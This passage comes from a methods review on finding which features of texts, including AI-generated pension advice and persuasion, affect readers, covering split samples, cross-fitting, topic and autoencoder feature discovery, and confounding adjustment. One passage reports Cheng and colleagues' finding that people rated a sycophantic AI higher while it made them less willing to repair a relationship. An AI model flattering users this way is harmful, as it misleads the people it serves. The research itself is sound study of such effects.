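Researchers could avoid both problems by writing the codebook before seeing any texts, but they would probably miss features they hadn't thought of. Egami and colleagues instead recommend a split sample, in which researchers develop g on one part of the data (the training set) and estimate effects on the other (the test set).

1. Split the data at random, by default into halves. Researchers should set the test set aside before doing anything else, including routine preparation such as deciding which rare words to drop. A survey company or another third party can hold it, so that others can be sure nobody looked.
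2. Discover g in the training set. Researchers can try as many codebooks as they like, and they can add texts from elsewhere if these are similar enough to be useful.
3. Validate g in the training set by reading texts and checking that the labels fit. Before going further, researchers should write down the labels, some example texts and the planned analysis.
4. Apply g to the test set once and estimate the effects, for example with a difference in means.
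5. Validate g again by checking that it also fits the texts in the test set. If it doesn't, researchers can report the failure but can't revise the codebook and try again on the same data.

The split solves the problem of shifting categories because researchers fix g before they use the test set. A different random assignment within the test set would not change the categories, so researchers can again define the bias of an estimate. The split also limits overfitting. If researchers try 20 useless features on the training set and test only the most promising one on the test set, their chance of a false finding is back to 5%. If they test three features, they need to correct for three tests, however many they tried on the training set.

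### Three experiments on immigration

Egami and colleagues used the procedure in a series of survey experiments about punishment. The outcome was the text of participants' own explanations, and the experiments involved no AI-generated writing. All participants heard or read about a 28-year-old man convicted of entering the United States illegally. In the treatment group, he had served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and the authorities had deported him before. In the control group, he had never been in prison.

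The first experiment used data from a telephone survey of 1,300 people in 2000. The interviewers asked for a reason only if someone said the man should not go to prison. The man's record probably affected who gave a reason, so the explanations are hard to compare.

In the second experiment, in summer 2017, the researchers asked all 1,299 participants to explain their answers. They used the training half to fit several topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. They chose one model and labelled its topics using three categories they had decided on beforehand: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they applied the model to the test half, they found that some labels were wrong, because people's answers also fell into other categories. They could easily have written better labels, but that would have fitted the codebook to the test data.

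They instead ran a third experiment with 1,094 people, excluding anyone who had taken part in the second. This time two researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on a final set before opening the test half. The 11 topics included "Depends on the circumstances" and "Punish to full extent of the law". People who had read about the man's criminal record wrote more about maximum punishment and deportation. People in the control group were more likely to write that he should be allowed to stay or that the punishment should depend on the circumstances.

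The first two experiments used different codebooks and had results in the same direction, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on one set of topics. The second experiment also shows why the last validation step matters. Without a test set, the researchers might have relabelled the topics and reported the result, and nobody would have known that the labels came after the estimates.

### What the split costs

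Estimating an effect on half the data makes its standard error about 41% larger, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Suppose 2,000 savers read either hedged or confident answers, and about half of them move their money. The standard error of the difference between the hedged and confident groups in the share who move their money is 2.2 percentage points with all 2,000 savers and 3.2 points with a test set of 1,000. If the true effect is 6 points, the chance of detecting it falls from about three in four to just under one in two.

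The two sets don't have to be the same size. In a study of consumer complaints, Egami and colleagues put only 10% of the texts in the training set, which raises standard errors by about 5%. This was feasible because 10% was still about 11,000 complaints. If a study has only a few hundred texts, 10% of them would be of little use for training. Researchers also have to choose the proportions before they know which features they will find or how large the effects will be.

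Another drawback is that the features depend on the split. In their preprint, Egami and colleagues measured this with 13,246 posts from six political blogs. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 or 5,000 posts, fitted a 20-topic model to each, and looked for the topics closest to "Obama" and "War". The results were reasonably stable with 5,000 posts but less so with 1,000. Estimates of how much more one side's blogs wrote about a topic also varied substantially. Much of this instability came from how the algorithm chose its starting point, so a better algorithm could reduce it. The simulation leaves out the people who would normally choose and label the topics, and their choices could also vary.

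The researchers don't regard this as a statistical error, because each split gives a valid estimate for the features found in it. Similarly, two teams evaluating a job-training scheme could both be right if one measured wages and the other measured well-being. But readers should treat a discovered feature as one thing that matters in the texts, and not conclude that features missing from the codebook have no effect.

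Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses an existing codebook that wasn't built from the experiment's data, so researchers can use all of that data for estimation instead of half. The codebook comes from a sparse autoencoder, a program trained on other texts to break a language model's internal activations into thousands of separate concepts. Testing so many concepts can produce many false positives. If a treatment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 495 of the other 9,900 by chance. Even if the tests also caught all 100 real effects, about 83% of the flagged concepts would be false positives.

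Carlson therefore uses a stricter threshold, which limits the chance of more than a chosen number of false discoveries. The simplest correction for 10,000 tests would require an estimate about 4.6 standard errors from zero, and Carlson's method sets a lower threshold than that. A single feature tested on half the data needs an estimate about 2.8 times the full sample's standard error. Splitting the data is therefore better for confirming one feature, if the training set leads researchers to the right one, while testing a large codebook is less likely to miss a feature nobody was looking for. Carlson's method still needs some separate texts, because a language model describes the flagged concepts and someone has to check its descriptions.

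### How cross-fitting differs

Cross-fitting also keeps data for fitting apart from data for estimation, but it lets researchers use everyone's data for both. They divide the data into, say, five folds, fit a prediction model on four of them and apply it to the fifth. They then rotate until each fold has had its turn. The final estimate is the average over the K folds:

θ̂ = (1/K) Σₖ θ̂ₖ

Here θ̂ₖ is the estimate from fold k, computed with a model fitted on the other folds. Because every fold contributes to the final estimate, researchers lose much less precision than with a single split.

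This average is meaningful only if all the θ̂ₖ estimate the same quantity. They do if researchers have already decided to estimate the effect of hedging and need the model only to predict how likely each saver was to move their money anyway. But if they use each set of training folds to discover features, they might find worked examples in one round and a reassuring tone in the next, and the average of those two effects wouldn't be the effect of either feature. Egami and colleagues add that researchers can't forget what they learned in the previous round. By the second rotation, a researcher reading the texts has already seen the data that should be new. Cross-fitting is therefore useful for prediction once the features are fixed, but it can't replace the split while researchers are still looking for features.

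*Large Language Models for Statistical Inference* (2025) reanalyzed the third immigration experiment without a codebook, using a language model and cross-fitting to test whether the explanations in the two groups differed at all. With 1,034 usable answers, the difference was 29.4 standard errors from zero. This is far stronger evidence of a difference than the topics gave, but it supports only the much vaguer claim that the explanations differed in some way. To conclude that the man's record led more people to call for deportation, researchers still need a category for deportation.

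Results from cross-fitting and related methods still depend on how the data are randomly split. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, reanalysed data on 390 parliamentary candidates in Sierra Leone, using ten folds to choose which of 48 characteristics to include in a model. Two results were especially common, a model with 14 characteristics and a model with none, each with a probability above 20%. Two researchers with identical data and code could get either, depending on how the computer shuffled the candidates.

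Ritzwoller and Romano recommend repeating the split and averaging the results until a second run of the whole procedure would be unlikely to differ by more than a chosen amount. This works well for a single number, such as the effect of hedging, but it can't stabilize a codebook, because researchers can't average a category for worked examples with a category for reassurance.

### Splitting AI-generated texts

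Language models can now do much of the discovery. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) tried this with 200 economics abstracts, which one of the researchers had divided into those that matched the researcher's own interests and those that didn't. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read half of the abstracts and proposed five themes that might distinguish the two groups. A different researcher then scored the other half for those themes. The paper reports four of the five differences as significant, but one of the four is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual 5% threshold. When the model did the scoring, the differences tended to be slightly larger in the half it had used to find the themes, which suggests mild overfitting.

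Experiments on AI outputs need some rules that opinion surveys don't. Several are in the literature, and others follow from the reasons for splitting the data.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use the test set once, and keep it out of all preparation | Published by Egami and colleagues |
| Don't change prompts after seeing test results | Published by Modarressi and colleagues for prompts that analyse texts; follows from the argument for prompts that write them |
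| Keep the model version fixed | Modarressi and colleagues warn that developers may change a model used for analysis; the rule itself follows from the argument |
| Keep all answers to one prompt on the same side of the split | Follows from the argument |
| Keep all ratings of one text on the same side of the split | Follows from the argument |

Ratings are the easiest data to split wrongly. Suppose researchers collect many people's ratings of 60 AI-generated messages and put half of each message's ratings in the training set and half in the test set. Both sets then contain the same messages, even though the raters differ. In the 2024 study of 720 political messages described earlier, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. With that much variation, a feature that has no effect but happens to appear in 30 of the 60 messages will still typically be associated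 with a difference of about 0.9 points (3.42 × √(2/30)), and this difference will tend to appear in both sets.

A researcher who searches through 20 such features will typically find one with an apparent effect of about 1.9 points. The effect will seem to be confirmed in the test set, because both sets contain the same good and bad messages. Recruiting more readers makes this worse, since it makes the estimate of the false effect more precise. If each set instead has its own 30 messages, with all their ratings, a chance pattern in one set is unlikely to recur in the other.

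Answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. If a user mentions a mortgage, most of the model's answers may compare pension fees to mortgage interest. If answers to that prompt are also unusually convincing for some other reason, and both the training and test sets contain some of them, the comparison will look effective in both sets. Researchers can avoid this by putting all the answers to a prompt in the same set, so that they test whether the pattern holds for new prompts. For the same reason, someone who rates several texts should not appear in both sets. When people and texts overlap in complicated ways, it may be simpler to collect a new test set with different people and prompts.

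Using the same model version for the training and test answers keeps them comparable. If a developer updates the chatbot after researchers collect the training answers, a rule based on words such as "might" and "possibly" could miss the phrases the updated model uses to hedge, and the researchers would be testing a different feature under the same name. Saving every answer before the split avoids this. The model that codes the texts also has to stay the same. Another risk is that its training data included the test data. Modarressi and colleagues guarded against this by creating the group labels themselves, so the labels could not have been in Gemini's training data.

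The rule about prompts is the hardest to follow in product development, where teams constantly revise prompts in response to test results. A developer who checks 20 useless prompt changes against the same test questions and users has the same problem as one who searches through 20 useless features, and those questions and users can no longer provide an independent test. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that a third party withhold the test data until researchers commit to the themes they want to test. Until then, researchers may change their prompts and discard or rewrite any theme the model proposes.

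### Errors that survive the split

Splitting the data protects against false discoveries due to chance, but not against confounding between features. The training and test sets come from the same collection of texts, so if hedged answers tend to leave out the figure for yearly savings in one set, they will tend to do so in the other. In the earlier example, the true effect of hedging was an 8-point drop in the share of savers who moved their money, but both sets would show a drop of about 10.7 points.

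A label can also be wrong in both sets. Modarressi and colleagues give the example of a language model that codes texts about boats as texts about cars. The difference between the groups may be real and may show up again in the test set, but it has nothing to do with cars. In their own study, a human scored abstracts from 0 to 3 for their focus on microeconomics, and one group averaged 0.89 against 0.55 for the other. Gemini scored the same abstracts and gave the second group the higher average, 0.55 against 0.38. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the reversal illustrates why the researchers want people to score at least some of the test set.

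Finally, a result from the test set applies to texts and people like those in the study. Egami and colleagues use the example of right-wing populism, which might be coded as support for Donald Trump in American editorials and as hostility to the European Union in British ones. Because a score of 0.9 means different things in the two countries, they recommend testing whether an effect has the same direction in both, not the same size. The same caution makes sense for two chatbots that express confidence in different words. If confident answers from each chatbot lead more savers to move their money, the finding generalizes in direction, but a larger effect for one chatbot could simply mean that its answers coded as confident were more extreme.

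## Methods that discover influential features

A researcher who reads 300 pension answers might notice the worked examples but miss something less obvious, such as how often the word "we" appears. Several algorithms search for such features automatically. They take a set of texts and a record of how people responded, and return a codebook function. Researchers have to estimate effects on separate data, as they do with a codebook written by hand.

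### Features that a text has or lacks

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, introduced a method called the supervised Indian buffet process. The name comes from a metaphor in which texts are diners at an endless buffet, and each takes a few of the dishes, which stand for features. The inputs are the words in each text, the outcome for each reader and a limit on the number of features. The algorithm looks for features that fit two equations at once:

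words in text i = Zᵢ A + noise

outcome for reader i = Zᵢ β + noise

Zᵢ is a row of ones and zeros showing which features text i has. The matrix A shows which words go with each feature, and β shows how much higher or lower the outcome tends to be when that feature is present.

An ordinary topic model divides each text into topic shares that add up to 100%. If an answer about pensions devotes a larger share to fees, it must devote a smaller share to something else, so researchers can't tell which change affected the reader. If each feature is instead coded as 1 (present) or 0 (absent), a text can gain one feature without losing another.

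The output is a list of typical words for each feature, and a person has to read the list and name the feature. In the test set, researchers infer each text's features from its words alone and then regress the outcome on those features. If they also used the outcome to decide which texts had a feature, they would build the effect into the measurement.

Fong and Grimmer tried the method on 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of candidates for Congress, with names removed. They had 1,886 Americans rate up to four biographies each on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The algorithm found ten features in half of the 5,303 ratings. The other half gave these estimates, among others:

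| Feature, as Fong and Grimmer describe it | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Military service (feature 10) | 4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
| Military record (feature 6) | 3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Advanced degree | 2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Political experience | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal experience | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

These intervals aren't corrected for testing ten features. With the simplest correction, an estimate has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, and only the two military features meet that threshold. The test may also have been less independent than the paper suggests. It describes the test set as new texts and respondents, but each biography had about four ratings. If Fong and Grimmer split the ratings without grouping them by biography, most biographies would be in both halves.

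Fong and Grimmer also claimed in the 2016 paper that randomizing texts is enough to identify the effects of their features. This is true only if the discovered features account for everything in the text that affects readers, an assumption they dropped in their later work on latent treatments. For example, if veterans' biographies also tend to mention fewer political jobs or more awards, and none of the ten features captures that difference, it could account for some of the 4 points.

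### Complaints and tweets

Egami and colleagues used the same algorithm to find out which features of consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency, lead to a prompt response. It found five features in the training set, which held 10% of the complaints. Complaints about mortgages, credit scores or credit cards were more likely to get a prompt response, and complaints that told a story or documented the problem in detail were less likely to.

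Nobody assigned these complaints at random. A customer with a complicated problem probably writes a longer story and waits longer for an answer, whatever the wording. Egami and colleagues suggest that a future study could work with people who are about to complain, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the person using it.

For their 2023 paper, Fong and Grimmer used ratings of Donald Trump's tweets from February to October 2017, collected by the polling company YouGov. The average ratings for each party group ranged from −200 to 200. They put two thirds of the tweets in the training set and kept all the ratings of each tweet in the same set. They ran the algorithm 45 times with different settings and starting points, and chose the run whose features they found most interesting.

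One feature covered attacks on the media and Hillary Clinton, with typical words such as "fake", "cnn" and "clinton". These tweets got lower ratings from every group, including Republicans. Since the tweets also contained fewer positive words, Fong and Grimmer repeated the analysis, adjusting for positive sentiment as measured with a dictionary.

| Readers | Effect of attacks | After adjusting for sentiment |
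|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −45.2 | −33.8 |
| Independents | −31.8 | −27.3 |
| Republicans | −18.9 | −15.3 |

Holding tone constant shrinks the effect among Democrats by a quarter, from −45 to −34. Which estimate is better depends on what counts as an attack. Fong and Grimmer treat tone as part of what makes an advertisement negative. By that reasoning, −45 is closer to the effect of attacking someone, while −34 is closer to the effect of mentioning Clinton and the media without changing the tone.

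### Phrases that predict a response

Lists of single words can miss features that people express in many ways. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, search for short phrases instead. A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The network then slides a set of filters along the text. Each filter is a pattern that the network compares with every run of, say, five words:

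activation = s(W · phrase + b)

W and b are learned in training, and s maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest activation in the text, and it predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of these activations. A penalty discourages different filters from learning the same pattern. Researchers then read the phrases that activate each filter most strongly and name the filter.

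One of the tests had a known answer because it used a content filter, made by the company Baidu, that reports the blacklisted phrases it finds. Ayers and colleagues ran 28,386 posts about COVID-19 from the Chinese social network Weibo through the filter. Given only the posts and the filter's decisions, the neural network recovered at least five of the most common blacklisted phrases, including "Wuhan virus". The features from the Indian buffet process didn't clearly match any of them. But human readers are much less predictable than a blacklist, which reacts to exact wording every time.

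The network predicted the outcome correctly for 76% of the consumer complaints, which is hardly better than guessing because 75% of the complaints in the sample had received a timely response. Ayers and colleagues list eight of the filters with the most weight, and in the test set only three had effects whose 95% intervals exclude zero. The filter with the largest positive weight, which they labelled "credit disputes", had an estimated effect of 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.10). Other filters may have picked up the same pattern, but a large weight in training is weak evidence of an effect.

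The network did suggest hypotheses that a topic model would not, such as that complaints with contractions get slower responses, though the interval for this effect includes zero. Ayers and colleagues don't regard their estimates from the complaints as causal, and recommend using the network to choose features for a follow-up experiment. If dates seemed to matter, for instance, researchers could write two complaints that differ only in whether they include dates.

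### Asking a language model what differs

Researchers can also give a language model two groups of texts and ask how they differ. Modarressi and colleagues tried this on economics abstracts, using a procedure in which the person who scores the held-out texts doesn't know which group each one came from. Their framework treats the text as the outcome, as in a study of how a treatment changed what people wrote.

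They also measure how much the themes leave out. A model first tries to tell which group each text belongs to from the full text, and a simpler model then tries to do so from the theme scores alone. In terms of accuracy, the comparison might look like this:

completeness = (accuracy with themes − accuracy by guessing) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy by guessing)

If guessing identifies the group correctly 50% of the time, the full text 80% and the themes 74%, completeness is 0.8. In their own trial, Modarressi and colleagues concluded that the themes captured almost all of the difference. A low score would be a reason for researchers to keep looking. Completeness measures only how well the themes predict the group, so a high score doesn't show that they caused anything.

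The approach is harder to use when the text is the treatment. Researchers could put the pension answers whose readers moved their money in one group and the rest in the other. Suppose half the answers are hedged, and hedging lowers the share of readers who move their money from 50% to 42%. Hedged answers would then make up 46% of the first group and 54% of the second. In samples of 100 answers from each group, chance often produces a gap of that size, so a model reading them could easily miss the hedging or propose a feature that doesn't affect readers' decisions.

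*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) used AI agents to propose and test features of successful replies on *ChangeMyView*, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed it. One finding was that replies that explain technical terms, or give analogies for them, change more minds than replies that only list the terms. Forum users wrote the replies and nobody assigned them at random, so the difference may arise because people who explain their terms also argue better in other ways.

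### Thousands of candidate concepts

A language model can read only a limited number of texts at once. Sparse autoencoders, the programs that Carlson used to get a ready-made codebook, can process a whole dataset. Let a be the list of numbers that represents a text, either an embedding or a model's internal activations. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list, z, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

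z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction â as close to a as possible while keeping all but a few entries of z at zero. Each entry then tends to respond to one concept, such as surprise or illegal immigration, so researchers can treat it as a feature.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an autoencoder on embeddings of the texts they wanted to study. They fitted a regression that predicts the outcome from all the autoencoder's features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and kept the features with nonzero coefficients. For each of these features, they gave GPT-4o ten texts with high activation and ten with low activation and prompted it to describe the difference. They repeated this several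 times and kept the description that best separated 200 sample texts.

The method was tested on congressional speeches, restaurant reviews and news headlines. On held-out data, 45 of the 60 descriptions significantly predicted the outcome, compared with at most 24 for any of three rival methods. If none of the descriptions had predictive value, about three would have been significant by chance.

The headlines are the most relevant case here because the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. Because of the random assignment, these differences aren't due to the kind of people who saw each headline. But a headline about a shocking discovery may also be longer or vaguer, which could explain the extra clicks,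 and Movva and colleagues present their results as hypotheses about what predicts clicks.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* leaves more of the choice to people. It starts from texts labelled for a broad concept, such as whether a comment at a Californian council meeting was civil, and looks for narrower features to vary in an experiment. After removing noisy features, the researchers rank the rest by the difference in average activation between the two classes:

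Δ = |E[z | civil] − E[z | uncivil]|

The researchers keep between 16 and 256 features and use them to predict the label in a series of regressions. Features that rank highly in most of the regressions go to the top of the list. The researchers then read the features' descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public database, and pick the features that are clear and relevant. One of the models they used has an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, so a person can read only the descriptions near the top of the list. They wanted the features for steering. They tested their estimates of causal effects on partly simulated data.

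The same paper notes that sparse autoencoders have performed worse than other methods on several benchmarks. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that these failures mostly involve concepts researchers already had in mind, and that autoencoders are much more useful for finding unknown ones. Researchers who already know they want to study hedging, for example, probably don't need an autoencoder to find it.

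### Unstable features

All of these methods can return different features when rerun. The features that the Indian buffet process finds depend on its starting point, which is why Fong and Grimmer had 45 runs to choose from. Ayers and colleagues retrained their network on resampled data, and its accuracy on the complaints stayed between 72% and 79%. This doesn't show that the features stayed the same, because two networks can predict equally well from different phrases. Ayers and colleagues leave open how to measure whether the features stay the same.

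Autoencoders have the same problem. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites another paper, titled "Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis". All the regressions use the same autoencoder, so a feature that ranks highly in many of them may still depend on that autoencoder. Other researchers can reproduce the list of features if the autoencoder is public, but a different autoencoder might produce a different list. Training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur would be a stricter check.

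An autoencoder can also split a concept into several features, or learn a general feature that does not activate where a more specific one does. Suppose half of the pension answers are hedged, and hedging causes an 8-point drop in the share of savers who move their money. A feature labelled "hedging" responds to "might" but not to "some experts believe", so it detects only half of the hedged answers. A third of the answers without the feature are then also hedged, and comparing answers with and without it gives an estimated drop of only 5.3 points.

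### Labels that don't match the feature

People draw conclusions from the label given to a pattern the algorithm finds, but some patterns have no good label. One feature in Trump's tweets combined tax cuts with support for Luther Strange, a Senate candidate in Alabama, and another combined North Korea with the stock market. An effect of the second feature could come from either subject.

A plausible label can also be misleading. One of the five features in the consumer complaints had "xxxx" as its top keyword, along with "letter" and "documents", and Egami and colleagues labelled it "Detailed". The agency replaces personal information with x's before it publishes complaints, so the x's are a reasonable sign that the customer gave names or dates. But whoever handled the original complaint presumably saw the details and not the x's, and a complaint can be detailed without containing anything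 the agency would remove.

Researchers usually use another model to check the labels given to an autoencoder's features. In the procedure described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model gets only a feature's label and predicts where in a text the feature will be active. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This check can expose a bad label, but a language model may make the same mistake when writing a label and when checking it.

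Movva and colleagues derived a limit on how much an imperfect label can distort a result. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, where the outcome runs from 0 to 1. Then:

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of two numbers: the share of texts fitting the label in which the feature is active, and the share of texts with the active feature that fit the label. q is the lower of the share of all texts without the feature and the share of all texts that don't fit the label.

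This guarantee is weak for effects as small as those in most persuasion studies. Suppose the feature is active in 10% of the pension answers, its label fits 10%, and m is 0.8, which seems high. The limit on the error is then 0.2/0.9, or 22 percentage points. If savers are 10 points more likely to move their money when the feature is active, the difference for answers that fit the label could be anything from 0 to 32 points. To guarantee a difference of at least 5 points, m would have to be above 0.95. The actual error will often be much smaller than the limit, but researchers can only find out by coding the test set for the label itself and estimating the effect again.

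### AI-written persuasion and advice

There may be no studies from 2025 or 2026 that ran one of these algorithms on AI-written persuasion or advice and then confirmed the features' effects on people's beliefs or decisions in held-out data, and any that exist are hard to find. The findings above that held up on new data, such as the bonus for military service and the extra clicks for surprising headlines, all come from text written by people.

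Several studies have done part of what is needed to discover which features of AI responses influence users. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to find which features people prefer in AI responses. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measured people's beliefs at several points in conversations with AI persuaders, but sorted the arguments into the traditional categories of logic, emotion and credibility. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for differences between AI models' responses, but did not measure how readers reacted.

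| Study | Text by AI? | What people did | Algorithm found the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues, headlines | No | Clicked | Yes |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Yes | Chose between responses | Yes |
| *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* | Yes | Reported beliefs | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with expert humans | Yes | Reported opinions | No |
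| *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Yes | Nothing measured | Yes |

*What's In My Human Feedback?* comes closest to discovering which features influence users' beliefs and decisions. Across seven datasets, a few interpretable features accounted for most of what could be predicted about which responses people preferred. But preferring a response is different from believing it or acting on it. In Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, people gave higher ratings to the sycophantic AI, which also made them less willing to repair a relationship. A search for features that people like could therefore find flattery without showing how it affects their decisions.

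AI-written texts can be very similar, which makes this gap harder for researchers to fill. An algorithm can discover a feature only if some texts have it and others don't. Suppose a chatbot recommends professional advice in 980 of 1,000 pension answers. The standard error for the effect of that recommendation is then about 3.6 times as large as it would be if half of the answers had it, and researchers would need almost 13 times as many answers to get the same precision. The algorithm will probably miss the recommendation, even if it has a large effect on savers. For this reason, *What's In My Human Feedback?* separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from the ones people express in it.

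AI-written persuasion may be especially uniform. For *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four language models write roughly 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages. They then used separate runs of the same models to distinguish persuasive texts from ordinary ones. On the English texts, detection scores were on average 9.75% higher for persuasion the models wrote freely than for human persuasion, and 20.42% lower for persuasion the models were told to make subtle. Modzelewski and colleagues suspect that models overuse obvious persuasive cues when they write freely. If nearly every message in an experiment contains the same cues, researchers can't measure the cues' effects.

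Mixing instructions or models adds variety, but it also introduces new sources of error. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found some differences between models that could plausibly affect persuasion, such as disclaimers about reliability, but it also found differences in corrupted characters and in punctuation marks at the ends of lines. If one model is more persuasive than the others and also uses a certain punctuation mark more often, an algorithm may return that mark as an influential feature. The result would replicate in the test set because the same model wrote some of those texts too.

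Researchers can reduce this problem by searching within each model's answers or by including the model in the regression that selects features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method of Movva and colleagues to adjust for any background variable the researcher specifies. The prompt is another obvious variable to adjust for, since instructions to be subtle or forceful change many properties of a text at once. But if a property appears only in the answers of one model or under one prompt, adjusting for the model or prompt leaves nothing to compare, and researchers would have to create new texts to study it.

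## Adjusting for the rest of the text

Once researchers have chosen a feature, they need to compare texts that differ in that feature but are otherwise alike. They can code other properties one at a time, such as whether a text warns about exit fees, but they may overlook some that matter. They could instead use a language model to turn each text into numbers and adjust for the whole text at once. This would account for every confounder in the text, but it would also adjust for the chosen feature, so texts that matched would no longer differ in it.

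### Why adjusting for every word fails

Suppose a chatbot gives four answers about moving a pension.

| Answer | Hedged? | States the yearly saving? |
|---|---|---|
| A. "You might save £200 a year by moving." | Yes | Yes |
| B. "You will save £200 a year by moving." | No | Yes |
| C. "It might be worth moving." | Yes | No |
| D. "You should move." | No | No |

A researcher who adjusts for the yearly saving compares A with B, and C with D. Half the answers in each pair are hedged, so the propensity score, the probability of hedging given what the researcher adjusts for, is 0.5. If the researcher adjusts for the full wording, each answer is in a group of its own. The codebook function g decides from the text alone whether an answer is hedged, so:

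Pr(Z = 1 | X) = g(X), which is always 0 or 1

This violates overlap, and more data won't help, because even if ten thousand savers read answer C, all of them read a hedged answer. Many estimators divide by the propensity score or by one minus it, and here one of the two is always zero.

In practice, researchers would estimate the propensity score from an embedding and get values very close to 0 or 1. A hedged answer with an estimated score of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, so one saver's decision can greatly change the result. Researchers therefore need a summary of the text that keeps what influences savers and drops what only helps predict whether an answer is hedged. The next section covers one option, removing the feature from the embedding and adjusting for what remains. The two methods below instead use the outcome to decide what to keep.

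### Adjusting for two predictions

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, reduce each text to two numbers, the predicted outcome with the feature and the predicted outcome without it:

Q₁(X) = E[Y | Z = 1, X] and Q₀(X) = E[Y | Z = 0, X]

The earlier invented figures for hedging and the yearly saving show why this helps. Y is 1 if a saver moves the money, so each prediction is the share of savers who would move it.

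| Answers | Share of all answers | Q₁ (if hedged) | Q₀ (if not hedged) | Share that are hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the saving | 50% | 39% | 50% | 20% |
| Don't state the saving | 50% | 35% | 40% | 60% |

All answers that state the saving have the same two predictions, whether or not they are hedged. A researcher who knows only the predictions can tell whether an answer states the saving but not whether it is hedged. The propensity scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so both groups contain hedged and unhedged answers to compare.

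The quantity that Gui and Veitch estimate is a controlled direct effect, averaged over the texts that have the feature:

effect = E[Q₁(X) − Q₀(X) | Z = 1]

Three quarters of the hedged answers don't state the saving, so the average effect of hedging among hedged answers is 0.75 × (−5) + 0.25 × (−11) = −6.5 percentage points. The average effect among all answers is −8 points. The raw difference between hedged and unhedged answers is −10.7 points.

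Gui and Veitch assume that some of the text, such as the word "might" here, reflects only the feature and affects readers only through it. Once a prediction accounts for the hedging, adding "might" doesn't improve it, so the prediction doesn't use the word. They also assume that the text contains every common cause of the feature and the outcome, that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that the rest of the text doesn't determine the feature.

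The estimation has three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome, with one output for texts that have the feature and another for texts that don't. Gui and Veitch used DistilBERT, a small model, and cross-fitting with five folds.
2. Estimate each text's propensity score, π, from its two predictions alone.
3. Combine the predictions and the scores:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Zᵢ(Yᵢ − Q̂₀ᵢ)/p − (1 − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ − Q̂₀ᵢ) × π̂ᵢ/(p(1 − π̂ᵢ)) ]

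Here p is the share of texts with the feature. The first term compares what savers did after reading a hedged answer with what the model predicts they would have done without the hedging. The second term uses the unhedged answers to correct errors in those predictions, giving the most weight to the ones that resemble hedged answers.

Suppose the model gives too little weight to the yearly saving and predicts 46% for unhedged answers with it and 44% for those without it, when the true figures are 50% and 40%. The first term alone would give an effect of −8.5 points. The correction adds 2 points, which gives the correct effect of −6.5. But if the model left out the saving altogether and made the same two predictions for every answer, the propensity scores would leave it out too. The estimate would then be −10.7 points, the same as with no adjustment.

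The correction also makes it easier to get valid confidence intervals. An interval based on predictions alone is valid only if the prediction error shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of texts, n, grows. Gui and Veitch prove that with the propensity score, the error only has to shrink faster than 1/n^¼, which is more realistic for a large neural network.

### Results with simulated outcomes

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The feature was whether a review gave five stars or one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome with a true effect of either 0 or 1 and varied the noise and the strength of the confounding, which gave eight settings. Without adjustment, the bias was about 1.1 under weaker confounding and 2.1 under stronger confounding.

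| | Predictions alone | Predictions and propensity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute bias, lowest to highest | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.11 |
| Share of 95% intervals containing the true effect | 0% to 2% | 57% to 87% |

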